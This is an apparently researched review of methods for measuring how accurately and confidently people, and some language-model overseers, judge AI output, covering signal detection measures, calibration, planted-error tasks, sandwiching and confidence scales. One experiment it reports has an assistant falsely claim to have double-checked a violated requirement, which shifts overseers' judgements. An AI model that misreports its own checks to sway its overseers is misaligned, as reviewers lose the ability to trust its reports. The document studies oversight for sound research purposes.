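# Measuring how well people know when they are right about AI output: tasks, indices and validation

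## What is measured when a person checks an AI's work

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system produces and step in when something is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One way oversight can work, according to the paper, is error detection, in which the overseer finds inadequate output and decides whether to override it. In practice, oversight often means that a person repeatedly reads an answer, a diagnosis or a piece of code that an AI has written and decides whether it is good enough.

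Researchers use an *oversight task* to study how people check an AI's work. In this task, a person judges whether an output is acceptable. The reviewer's decision to accept or reject one output is the *verdict*. Experimenters often insert the flaws themselves, as *planted errors*, so that they know which verdicts are right. The reviewer also states their *confidence*, which is how likely they think their verdict is to be right, given as a probability or a rating on a scale.

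Confidence matters because it affects whether a reviewer moves on to the next item or first looks again, runs a test or asks a colleague. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. Some of the agent's code contained a planted error that the automatic checks missed. Participants handed in work containing such an error 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, too high to prompt a second look. This rating comes close to measuring confidence in a decision to accept the work.

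### The verdict and the judgement about it

The verdict is a judgement about the AI's output, and confidence is a judgement about the verdict, which Katyal and Fleming (2024) call "a judging of one's own judgment" in *The future of metacognition research*. Much older experiments, unrelated to AI, collected the same two judgements. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a report from the early 1980s, opens with a quiz question: which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal, and what is the probability that your chosen answer is correct? This becomes an oversight task if the person is instead shown a chatbot's answer and chooses whether to accept or reject it.

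Psychologists call the two layers type 1 and type 2, and each has its own successes and failures. In type 1, a reviewer who rejects a flawed output scores a *hit*, and one who rejects a sound output commits a *false alarm*. The reviewer can also miss a flaw or correctly accept a sound output. Type 2 concerns only whether the verdict was right and how confident the reviewer was, regardless of which of these four outcomes occurred. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) presents this as a table, with right and wrong verdicts in the rows and high and low confidence in the columns. A reviewer who rejects a sound output with high confidence has failed at both layers, while one who rejects it with serious doubt has failed at type 1 but done fairly well at type 2.

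Gaube and colleagues also describe two layers, but theirs are parts of an organisation. The task layer consists of the AI and the people who work with it, and the oversight layer consists of the people who monitor that work. A verdict and the confidence in it both belong to the oversight layer.

### Confidence, trust and the AI's own certainty

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a contract and labels its answer 90% certain. The reviewer believes from experience that this chatbot is right about 70% of the time. She notices that the answer cites a clause the contract does not contain, rejects the answer, and is 99% sure that she was right to. The 90% is the AI's reported confidence, the 70% is her trust in the AI, and the 99% is her confidence in her own verdict. All three are probabilities of being right, and people call each of them "confidence". If asked "How confident are you in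 this answer?", she would give a figure near zero, which an analyst could misread as doubt about her verdict when she is almost certain of it.

Trust and confidence can also coincide, which makes them harder to tell apart. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concerns people judging the output of AI systems known to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". If such a system is right nine times in ten, a reviewer can accept every output unread, state 90% confidence each time, and be right 90% of the time. Her figures would be accurate, but they would only repeat her trust in the system and would not indicate which outputs were wrong.

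Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately. Before planning an event such as a staff retreat, 200 participants rated how confident they were in planning it and how confident they were in a generative AI's information for planning it. People who then asked for the AI's advice tended to have more confidence in the AI and less in themselves. A second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to receive the advice or not, and receiving it raised both ratings. The two ratings don't always move together, so neither can substitute for the other. The self-rating covered the whole planning task, not participants' judgment of the advice. This difference mattered because the researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan, and participants who relied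 on the advice tended not to check it thoroughly enough to notice.

The AI's reported confidence is a separate quantity, which the reviewer can treat as evidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge, over 50 trials, whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour in a display of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Li and Steyvers then fitted a model that estimated each person's baseline trust in the AI and sensitivity to its reported confidence. At the start, the typical participant assumed that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. Trust changed with feedback, and among people who saw an overconfident AI, the share of correct verdicts rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. The study measured verdicts and how trust adapts, but participants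 did not rate their own verdicts, so it did not measure how well they knew when those verdicts were right.

The three can influence one another even when a study defines them separately. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to make three rounds of 40 income predictions, first alone, then with an AI that displayed its confidence, then alone again. Participants' confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's during the second round and stayed nearer to it in the third. Immediate feedback on who was right weakened the effect. Showing reviewers the AI's confidence may therefore change what an experiment is meant to measure.

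### Three reviewers who are right equally often

Three imaginary reviewers each judge 200 AI answers, 100 of them flawed. Each is right on 150. Reviewers A and B use three levels of confidence equally often, while Reviewer C reports 75% confidence every time.

| Reviewer | Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| A | 75% | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
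| A | 55% | 60 | 33 | 27 | 55% |
| B | 95% | 80 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| B | 75% | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| B | 55% | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| C | 75% | 200 | 150 | 50 | 75% |

A test that scored only the verdicts would give all three reviewers the same score. Suppose a second person has time to recheck 60 of each reviewer's verdicts, and starts with those the reviewer was least sure of. A's 60 contain 27 of her 50 errors, and B's contain 15 of his. C's ratings give no basis for choosing, so the second person has to pick at random, and 60 random verdicts would contain about 15 errors. If the second person corrects every error among the 60, A's work goes from 150 right to 177, and B's and C's to about 165. B used three levels of confidence, but his ratings are no more useful than C's for choosing which verdicts to recheck.

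Even A's ratings are of limited help in finding eight of her errors, which are among the 80 verdicts she was surest of. A second checker who starts with the verdicts she was least sure of will check the other 120 before reaching them.

Four quantities summarize the table. *Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right. A well-calibrated reviewer is right about 75% of the time when 75% confident. *Discrimination*, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates the reviewer's right verdicts from the wrong ones. *Efficiency*, or metacognitive efficiency, is discrimination relative to what the reviewer's accuracy on the task would allow.

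All three reviewers have an accuracy of 75%. C is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. A discriminates and is well calibrated, except that when she says 95% she is right 90% of the time. B is poorly calibrated and does not discriminate. He is overconfident when he says 95%, underconfident when he says 55%, and no more likely to be right in the first case than in the second.

A person can also discriminate perfectly and be badly calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), which studies the confidence that language models report in their own answers, gives the extreme case of someone who says 100% whenever they are right and 99% whenever they are wrong. A second checker who noticed the pattern could find every error, but anyone who took a single 99% at face value would think a wrong answer was almost certainly right.

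Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that one can often correct an AI's calibration afterwards by rescaling its confidence figures, whereas improving its discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training. Rescaling also works for people. A manager with enough of A's past record could read her 95% as 90%, which would make her perfectly calibrated without changing her discrimination. The same method would turn all of B's figures into 75%, making him equivalent to C.

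A study that compared only mean confidence with mean accuracy would find no difference between A and B. Both have a mean confidence of 77%, because they use the same levels equally often, so both are two points overconfident overall. Such comparisons are common. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that on one problem, participants' confidence in their ability to verify was 80.0% while accuracy was 47.8%. A gap that wide is good evidence of overconfidence in the group, but it doesn't show whether the people who were surer were also more likely to be right, which someone with a limited budget for second checks would want to know. Fleming and Lau object similarly to asking a person for one overall rating of their own ability, because the answer mixes a general tendency to give high ratings with a real inability to spot one's own mistakes. The remedy is to collect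 a confidence rating for each of many verdicts.

Efficiency is needed when reviewers differ in accuracy. A reviewer who cannot tell flawed answers from sound ones and guesses will get half of this set right by luck. Fleming and Lau observe that nobody can identify their own lucky guesses by introspection, so this reviewer's discrimination has to be zero, however self-aware they are. When verdicts rest on better evidence, confidence has more to draw on, and discrimination tends to rise even if self-knowledge does not improve. A reviewer may therefore discriminate better than a colleague simply because they had easier answers to check. That cannot explain why A discriminates better than B and C, because all three are equally accurate.

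### Where the measures come from

Psychologists collected confidence ratings long before anyone used them in checking machines. Fleming and Lau trace the practice to Peirce and Jastrow's work on perception, and quote Henmon's early conclusion that confidence and accuracy generally go together, but "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy". Researchers in judgement and decision-making made a separate field of calibration, which concerns whether, for example, events that an analyst calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed this research for the US Department of Defense in *Calibration of Probabilities*. They found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and that most other people were poorly calibrated, usually overconfident. The forecasters had years of daily practice, but the review could not establish that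 practice was the reason. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) extended the survey to 1980 in *Calibration of probabilities*.

A second line of work began with research on learning and memory. A 1979 paper by the developmental psychologist John Flavell made the term "metacognition" prominent. It means people's knowledge and monitoring of their own thinking. As Katyal and Fleming retell it, Flavell opened with the observation that when older children studied some material and said they were ready, they usually were, while younger children who said so usually were not. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) compared the two lines of work and noted that they had reached somewhat different conclusions. Memory researchers had stressed how important it is that people can monitor their own memories, while decision researchers had checked people's stated probabilities against how often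 they were right.

For some time, memory researchers measured metacognition with simple correlations between confidence and accuracy. These correlations change when a person simply gives high ratings more freely, or when the task gets easier. The solution came from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how an observer tells a signal from noise. It separates the ability to tell them apart from the readiness to report a signal. Fleming and Lau's 2014 paper summarised how to apply the same separation to confidence. It distinguished metacognitive bias, a general tendency to report high or low confidence, from sensitivity and efficiency, and connected all three to the older work on calibration.

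These ideas have reached AI oversight only recently, and unevenly. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. This describes how overseers reach a verdict and doesn't cover their confidence in it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) applies the classical definition of calibration to AI-assisted work, on the ground that two people can produce identical output but differ radically in their ability to find its errors. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) cite Flavell as well as Fleming and Lau, and apply the idea to 541,621 review events from an AI-assisted accounting system. But the bookkeepers never stated how sure they were. Sinha and Pandey instead infer "calibration" from whether a reviewer's corrections survived later review by someone else, which is closer to a measure of accuracy.

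## Building tasks in which the right verdict is known

The person who reviews a bookkeeper's correction may also be wrong, so whether the correction survives doesn't reliably show whether it was right. To score verdicts properly, researchers need an answer key that doesn't depend on the people they are testing. Ordinary AI output has no such key, so they build tasks from outputs whose faults they already know.

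### Where the answer key comes from

Planting errors gives a designer the most control. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. A scorer can use this description to check whether a reviewer who rejected the code found the bug or only objected to a harmless quirk. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

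A planted error can be very small. One example in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific manuscripts, changed "a 2.25× speed-up" to "a 2.5× speed-up" but left the correct figure in the results. A careful reader could find the contradiction without outside knowledge. The original manuscript could serve as the sound version if it had no errors of its own.

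Other designers start from questions with settled answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of an AI model each argued for one statement, and a person judged which was true. The answer key is secure, but the task doesn't test how people judge partly right answers, which are common in real AI output.

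When errors occur naturally, experts can supply the right verdicts. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, asked people to sort photographs of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous, and took the right answers from three hospital pathologists. Expert labels are expensive, though, and any error the experts miss is marked as correct in the answer key. McAleese and colleagues also kept a set of natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught. People generally found these easier to spot than the planted ones, which is unsurprising given how they were selected.

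A designer can also take a question that anyone could answer from the right document and withhold the document from the reviewer. Several experiments on AI debate did this by letting only the debaters read a story, not the judge. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues report that debate helped judges more than a single AI adviser did when the source text was hidden from the judges. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat simply answering the question. A finding from a hidden-text task may therefore not carry over to a reviewer who could look things up.

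### Sandwiching

The best-known plan for testing people on work beyond their own expertise is *sandwiching*, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned it into an experimental method in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The researcher picks a task at which an AI model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, which places the model between the two groups. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who judge the results only at the end. This puts the non-experts in roughly the position of someone supervising an AI that knows more than they do, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they were right.

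Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, using the published answers in place of experts. Some questions came from specialist exams. Others were about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants could consult for only five minutes. Participants could question a chatbot freely before answering.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
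| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The results come from only eight people, four for each task. The researchers excluded two others, one from each group, because they scored far above the rest without help (84% and 89%) and were too good to count as non-experts. Excluding them was consistent with the design, but it made it harder to observe cases in which the model's help was useless.

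Participants also saw the right answer after every question. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this removes one of the main difficulties of oversight, having to recognise without an answer key when one's method has become reliable. This is a serious problem for a study of confidence, because people who keep seeing their results can learn how often they are right without getting better at judging a particular answer.

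Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the coding to an AI. It measures success by the gap between non-expert and expert supervision. The method needs experts who can judge the work, which limits how far ahead of people the model can be.

### Separating ability from readiness to reject

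With an answer key, each verdict on a flawed output is a hit or a miss, and each verdict on a sound output is a false alarm or a correct acceptance. Signal detection theory turns the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into measures of ability and of readiness to reject. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed the theory as a framework for human oversight.

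The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is flawed. This amount follows one bell curve for sound outputs and another for flawed ones. The curves overlap because sound outputs can look suspicious and flawed ones can look fine. The reviewer rejects an output when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres.

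With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is about 0.67 and z(0.25) is about −0.67. The formulas come from placing the midpoint between the curves at zero, so that sound outputs are centred on −d′/2 and flawed ones on +d′/2. The share of flawed outputs beyond the threshold gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the share of sound outputs beyond it gives z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves d′, and adding them leaves −2c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) notes that these versions of the formulas assume that both curves have the same spread.

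Suppose two new reviewers, D and E, each judge 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs.

| | Reviewer D | Reviewer E |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs rejected | 75 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 25 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| d′ | 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.35 | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 |
| c | 0 | −½ (0.25 − 1.28) = 0.51 |

D leans toward neither accepting nor rejecting. E wants more evidence before she rejects an output, so she misses more flaws and raises fewer false alarms. Her d′ is slightly higher than D's, and if she lowered her criterion to zero, she would judge about 78% of outputs correctly. But with 100 outputs of each kind, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance. The difference in criterion is more than three times its standard error and is very probably real.

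A reviewer with a low d′ needs training, better tools or more time, while one with a poorly placed criterion may only need to be told how much harm a missed flaw can do. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) used this distinction to check a training session on spotting AI-generated images. The session showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, so it might have just taught them to answer "AI" more often. But d′ rose by 0.36, while the criterion changed by only 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

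A high hit rate can look like good error detection even when the false-alarm rate is also high. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10 datasets on people who received AI advice. When the AI disagreed with their first judgement, people kept their own answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. If keeping their answer counts as rejecting the AI's, d′ is only about 0.43 and c is about −0.63, so people rejected most advice that contradicted them and were only slightly more likely to do so when it was wrong.

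The sign of c depends on how a hit is defined. A positive c indicates reluctance to accept advice if a hit means accepting good advice. In an oversight task, where a hit means rejecting a flawed output, it indicates reluctance to reject.

### When only a few outputs are flawed

D and E were equally accurate because half of the outputs were flawed. If they judged 2,000 outputs, of which 100 (5%) were flawed, and kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, D would catch 75 flaws and wrongly reject 475 sound outputs, so he would still be right 75% of the time. E would catch 60 flaws and wrongly reject 190 sound outputs, which would raise her accuracy to 88.5%. Someone who accepted every output without reading it would catch no flaws but would be right 95% of the time.

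Trying to maximise accuracy would make D a worse safeguard. If he kept his d′ of 1.35 and moved his threshold to the most accurate point, his c would be about 2.2. He would then catch about seven of the 100 flaws, and his accuracy would be 95.1%, hardly better than if he accepted everything. This happens because accuracy gives missed flaws and false alarms equal weight, and when flaws are rare there are far more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a flaw.

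In this arithmetic, d′ and c don't depend on the share of flawed outputs, but people change their criterion when that share changes. The effect is best known from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, searchers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average, while sensitivity didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower, but the direction was consistent.

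These experiments used pictures, and reviewing a contract or a program may work differently. Still, they suggest that a d′ from a test in which half the items are flawed may carry over to a workplace where flaws are rare, but that a criterion from the same test probably won't. A designer who needs the criterion has to make flaws about as rare in the test as they are at work. If 5% of outputs are flawed at work, the test needs about 2,000 outputs to include 100 flawed ones.

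Many studies compromise between a realistic error rate and an even split of correct and flawed items. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which 20 doctors checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. This mix is less artificial than an even split, but with only four flawed replies, a doctor's hit rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

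### What the other choices cost

A designer can prepare each output in a sound and a flawed version that are otherwise identical, so that people can't use length, topic or style to spot the flawed ones. Each person should see only one version, because comparing the two would expose the error. This doubles the number of people needed to get the same number of verdicts on each version. Editing can also leave traces. When McAleese and colleagues trained AI models to tell edited code from untouched code, small models struggled, which is some evidence that the planted bugs weren't recognizable from superficial features.

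A miss is clearly the reviewer's failure if the evidence that reveals the flaw is on the screen. Without that evidence, a flawed output may look exactly like a sound one, so a low d′ may reflect the material more than the person. But showing the evidence may let reviewers catch every flaw, in which case their scores won't reveal differences in ability. McAleese and colleagues took a realistic middle course by letting reviewers run the code and consult reference manuals, though this meant they were partly measuring the reviewers' persistence.

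Varying the difficulty protects against a test that everyone passes or everyone fails. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers at several levels, from subtle to blatant. The strongest AI reviewers found 57–73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest found fewer than 5% even of the blatant ones, so no single level would have been informative about both groups. But mixing blatant and nearly invisible flaws also makes the evidence vary more among flawed outputs. The assumption behind d′, that evidence is equally spread for flawed and sound outputs, then becomes less plausible, and d′ may change when a reviewer changes only the threshold for calling an output flawed.

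The number of items per person depends largely on how long each takes. Epping and colleagues could require at least 200 verdicts from each person because judging a photograph of a cell takes only a glance. The code reviewers in McAleese and colleagues' study took a median of about 50 minutes per example. At that rate, 200 examples would take each reviewer more than 160 hours. Carro and colleagues asked each of 507 people for a single verdict after an AI debate or consultation. This kept people from carrying lessons over from one debate to the next, but one verdict is almost no evidence of a person's ability.

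Perfect scores are also a problem in short tests. A reviewer who catches every flaw has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, which Caruso and colleagues also used, replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N) and a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of items used to calculate the rate. A reviewer who makes no errors then gets a d′ of 3.3 on a test with 10 flawed and 10 sound outputs, but 5.2 on a test with 100 of each. It is therefore misleading to compare perfect or nearly perfect reviewers across tests of different lengths.

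Feedback keeps people motivated and helps them learn the task, but they also learn from it how common flaws are. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial made the shift in criterion nearly one standard deviation larger. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment in which the main set of cells, 20% of them cancerous, was mixed with practice images on which people received feedback. When 20% of the practice images were also cancerous, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the main set. When half the practice images were cancerous, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though the main set had not changed.

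Practice on known flaws may also help only with flaws of the same kind. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for two rare letters and inserted extra trials with feedback. The extra trials mainly reduced misses of whichever letter appeared in them more often. Similarly, an oversight test that gives feedback on planted arithmetic mistakes could measure how well people find arithmetic mistakes. One way to avoid this is to give feedback during practice but not during the test.

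Time limits can turn ordinary people into non-experts. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes for story questions that would normally need 15–30 minutes of reading. The score then partly reflects reading speed. When time ran out, the software submitted whatever answer was selected, so some recorded answers may not have been considered choices. Caruso and colleagues found no clear effect of time limits on the shift in criterion, but the tasks with tight limits also tended to differ in other ways, such as having fewer objects to search.

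### An experiment that changed only the presentation

In *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a task with unusually tight control to study how an AI's account of its own work affects the overseer who checks it. The overseers were also language models, so the researchers could repeat each item under many conditions.

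In each of 19 tasks, a user wants something that meets several requirements, and an assistant recommends one option. One user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with reasonable prices, good food and good service. In the sound version, the assistant recommends Le Sel, which meets all three requirements; in the flawed version, it recommends Chateau West, which is too expensive. The evidence against the flawed choice is always on the screen. In this task, the overseer sees both restaurants among the candidates, along with seven excerpts from customer reviews, including one customer's complaint about an "$80 substandard meal for two".

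Chen and colleagues changed only two features of the display. The assistant's account of its work had four levels: no account, a four-step summary, a detailed walk through every requirement, and the same walk plus a claim to have double-checked the requirement that the flawed option violates. The review excerpts either named the restaurant they described or omitted its name. Five models judged every combination three times, which makes 5 × 19 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 4,560 judgements, of which 4,551 were usable. Since the recommendation and the evidence for each item stayed the same, any change in verdicts had to come from the display.

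The overseers caught between 99.3% and 100% of the flaws at each level of detail, and in 98% of those cases they named the requirement that the option violated. But they rejected sound recommendations more often as the account became more detailed. When the excerpts did not name the restaurant, the overall false-alarm rate rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. The rate for the most affected model, one of Alibaba's Qwen series, rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the account that included the false claim of double-checking. The rates for two Claude Opus models from Anthropic rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

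Naming the restaurant in each excerpt cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. Without the names, around 60% of the reasons overseers gave for rejecting sound work were that they couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. No overseer gave this reason once the names were included. But in three of the five models, false alarms still rose as the account became more detailed, so the missing names explain only part of the effect.

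Chen and colleagues conclude that detailed accounts shifted the criterion but left sensitivity intact. The rise in false alarms is well established, but there is very little evidence for the claim about sensitivity. In the condition without names, c fell from −0.94 with no account to −1.59 with the detailed one, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66 and misses fell from about four in 285 to none. If those four misses had remained, the same false-alarm rates would have given a d′ of about 1.9, which would have looked like a loss of sensitivity. When reviewers catch nearly everything, d′ depends heavily on a few misses and on the correction for perfect scores.

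The study also shows that the harm from a shift in criterion depends heavily on the share of flawed work. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of sound and flawed items, the detailed account would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 5% of items are flawed and the rates stay the same, that figure rises to about 285.

Human reviewers would need a different schedule, because each item has 16 versions (two recommendations, four accounts and two ways of presenting the excerpts) and a person who had seen one would remember the answer when the next appeared. Each participant should therefore see each item only once, with the versions spread across many participants and the items shuffled, since people tire and learn. Nineteen items would give each person about nine or ten flawed outputs, enough to compare groups but too few for a useful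 individual d′. The errors would also have to be harder to find, or human reviewers might catch nearly all of them, as the models did. People might not react in the same direction as the models, either. A long, confident account might make them suspicious, or it might persuade them that somebody had already done the checking.

### Equal performance with different thresholds

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found that the way an AI presents its help can shift people's criterion without a detectable change in accuracy. They showed 290 people puzzles of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people worked alone. Others received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some of them saw only the recommendation, while others also got an explanation or tools for exploring other interpretations. A "hypothesis-driven"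 group got help with exploring the evidence and its uncertainties but no recommendation.

The criterion, c, differed significantly between the groups, but d′ and accuracy did not. Benk and Miller scored accuracy with a measure that also takes account of stated certainty. In this study a hit means recognising a theme that is there, so a lower c means that people needed less evidence to say yes. Compared with people working alone, c was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploration tools added. In the hypothesis-driven group it was 0.09 lower, which was not statistically significant. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no measurable effect on their criterion.

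People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the hypothesis-driven approach and 28.9 with a plain recommendation, so an employer who looked only at accuracy and speed would choose the recommendation. Whether that is a mistake depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In Benk and Miller's motivating example, a forensic analyst is looking for a suspect, and a lower threshold means more false accusations.

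The evidence for equal performance is weaker than the evidence for different criteria. Participants judged only 10 puzzles in training and 10 in the test, so one changed answer could move a person's hit or false-alarm rate by more than 10 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed a modest difference in sensitivity. Participants were also solving puzzles with an AI's help, which is somewhat different from accepting or rejecting its finished work.

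## Asking reviewers how sure they are

Hit and false-alarm rates can be calculated from reviewers' verdicts alone. To study confidence, a researcher also has to ask reviewers how sure they are, and the wording, scale and timing of the question affect what the answers mean.

### Confidence in the verdict or in the AI's answer

Researchers can ask a reviewer how likely the AI's answer is to be right, or how likely her verdict on it is to be right. A reviewer who thinks an answer has a 20% chance of being right and rejects it should answer 20% to the first question and 80% to the second. If the verdict is yes/no, researchers can convert one response to the other. If q is the stated probability that the AI's answer is right, the reviewer's confidence in her verdict is q when she accepts the answer and 1 − q when she rejects it.

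The conversion needs the verdict as well as q. Using the larger of q and 1 − q without the verdict works only if everyone accepts above 50% and rejects below it. Someone checking medical advice might reject a reply that she thinks is 70% likely to be sound, because a 30% chance of harm is too high. Her confidence that the reply is flawed is 30%, but this shortcut would record it as 70%. To avoid such cases, the instructions can ask reviewers to choose the verdict more likely to be correct and ignore the consequences.

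The conversion also fails when the reviewer has to supply the right answer. On a question with four options, she may be 80% sure that the AI chose wrongly but only 40% sure of her own choice.

In Li and Steyvers's dot experiment, people judged an AI's answers by its stated confidence. Each person saw one of four kinds of AI, each correct half the time. The experiment measured people's beliefs about the AI but not how confident they were in their own verdicts.

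| AI's stated confidence | Typical value when right | Typical value when wrong | Correct verdicts, first 10 trials | Correct verdicts, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time in any group. People learned to adjust to an overconfident or underconfident AI, but many couldn't adjust to one that was more confident when it was wrong. In this reversed group, 44% of people were still right on 60% or fewer of the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

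Li and Steyvers also calculated a calibration score by comparing, at each level of the AI's confidence, how often the AI was right with how often participants said it was. But participants did not state a probability q, so there is none to convert. If everyone says "correct" whenever the AI reports 80%, the score is the same whether they feel 55% or 99% sure.

### Percentages and ratings

A scale from 50% to 100% suits a reviewer who has chosen the more likely of two verdicts, because 50% then means a pure guess. It also stops reviewers from entering 0% to mean they are certain the AI is wrong. But it gives them no way to report that they have just noticed their own mistake.

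A scale from 0% to 100% does allow this, but a low number may also be a mistake. *Confirmation bias* looked at 72 conversations after which participants answered correctly even though the AI's initial guess had been wrong. In four, the participant seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

Removing such cases can introduce bias. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 588 people each answered ten questions and rated their confidence. The baseline sample kept only the 545 who reported at least 50% confidence on more than half of the questions. This rule probably removes some people who misread the scale, but if a question has more than two options, it can also remove people who were honestly unsure. Average confidence in the remaining sample was 70% and accuracy was 66%. Dropping the people who often gave low ratings may have created part of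 that gap.

Verbal labels and ratings from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 are quick to use, and they can show whether a person was more confident in their right verdicts than in their wrong ones, but they can't show calibration without an assumption about what probability each rating stands for. A rating of 4 out of 5 could mean 80% (four-fifths), 75% (three-quarters of the way from 0% to 100%) or 87.5% (three-quarters of the way from 50% to 100%). A reviewer who is right 80% of the time when she says 4 is calibrated under the first interpretation, underconfident under the second and overconfident under the third.

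### When to ask

A slider that runs from "certainly flawed" to "certainly sound" collects the verdict and the confidence rating together, so the two can't contradict each other. Asking for confidence after the verdict lets reviewers record a change of mind, which the slider doesn't. But reviewers may keep checking the output before they rate their confidence, so that the rating rests on more evidence than the verdict did. A designer can limit this by hiding the output as soon as the reviewer gives a verdict. The choice between the two methods may also affect reliability, the consistency of scores when the same person is measured again.

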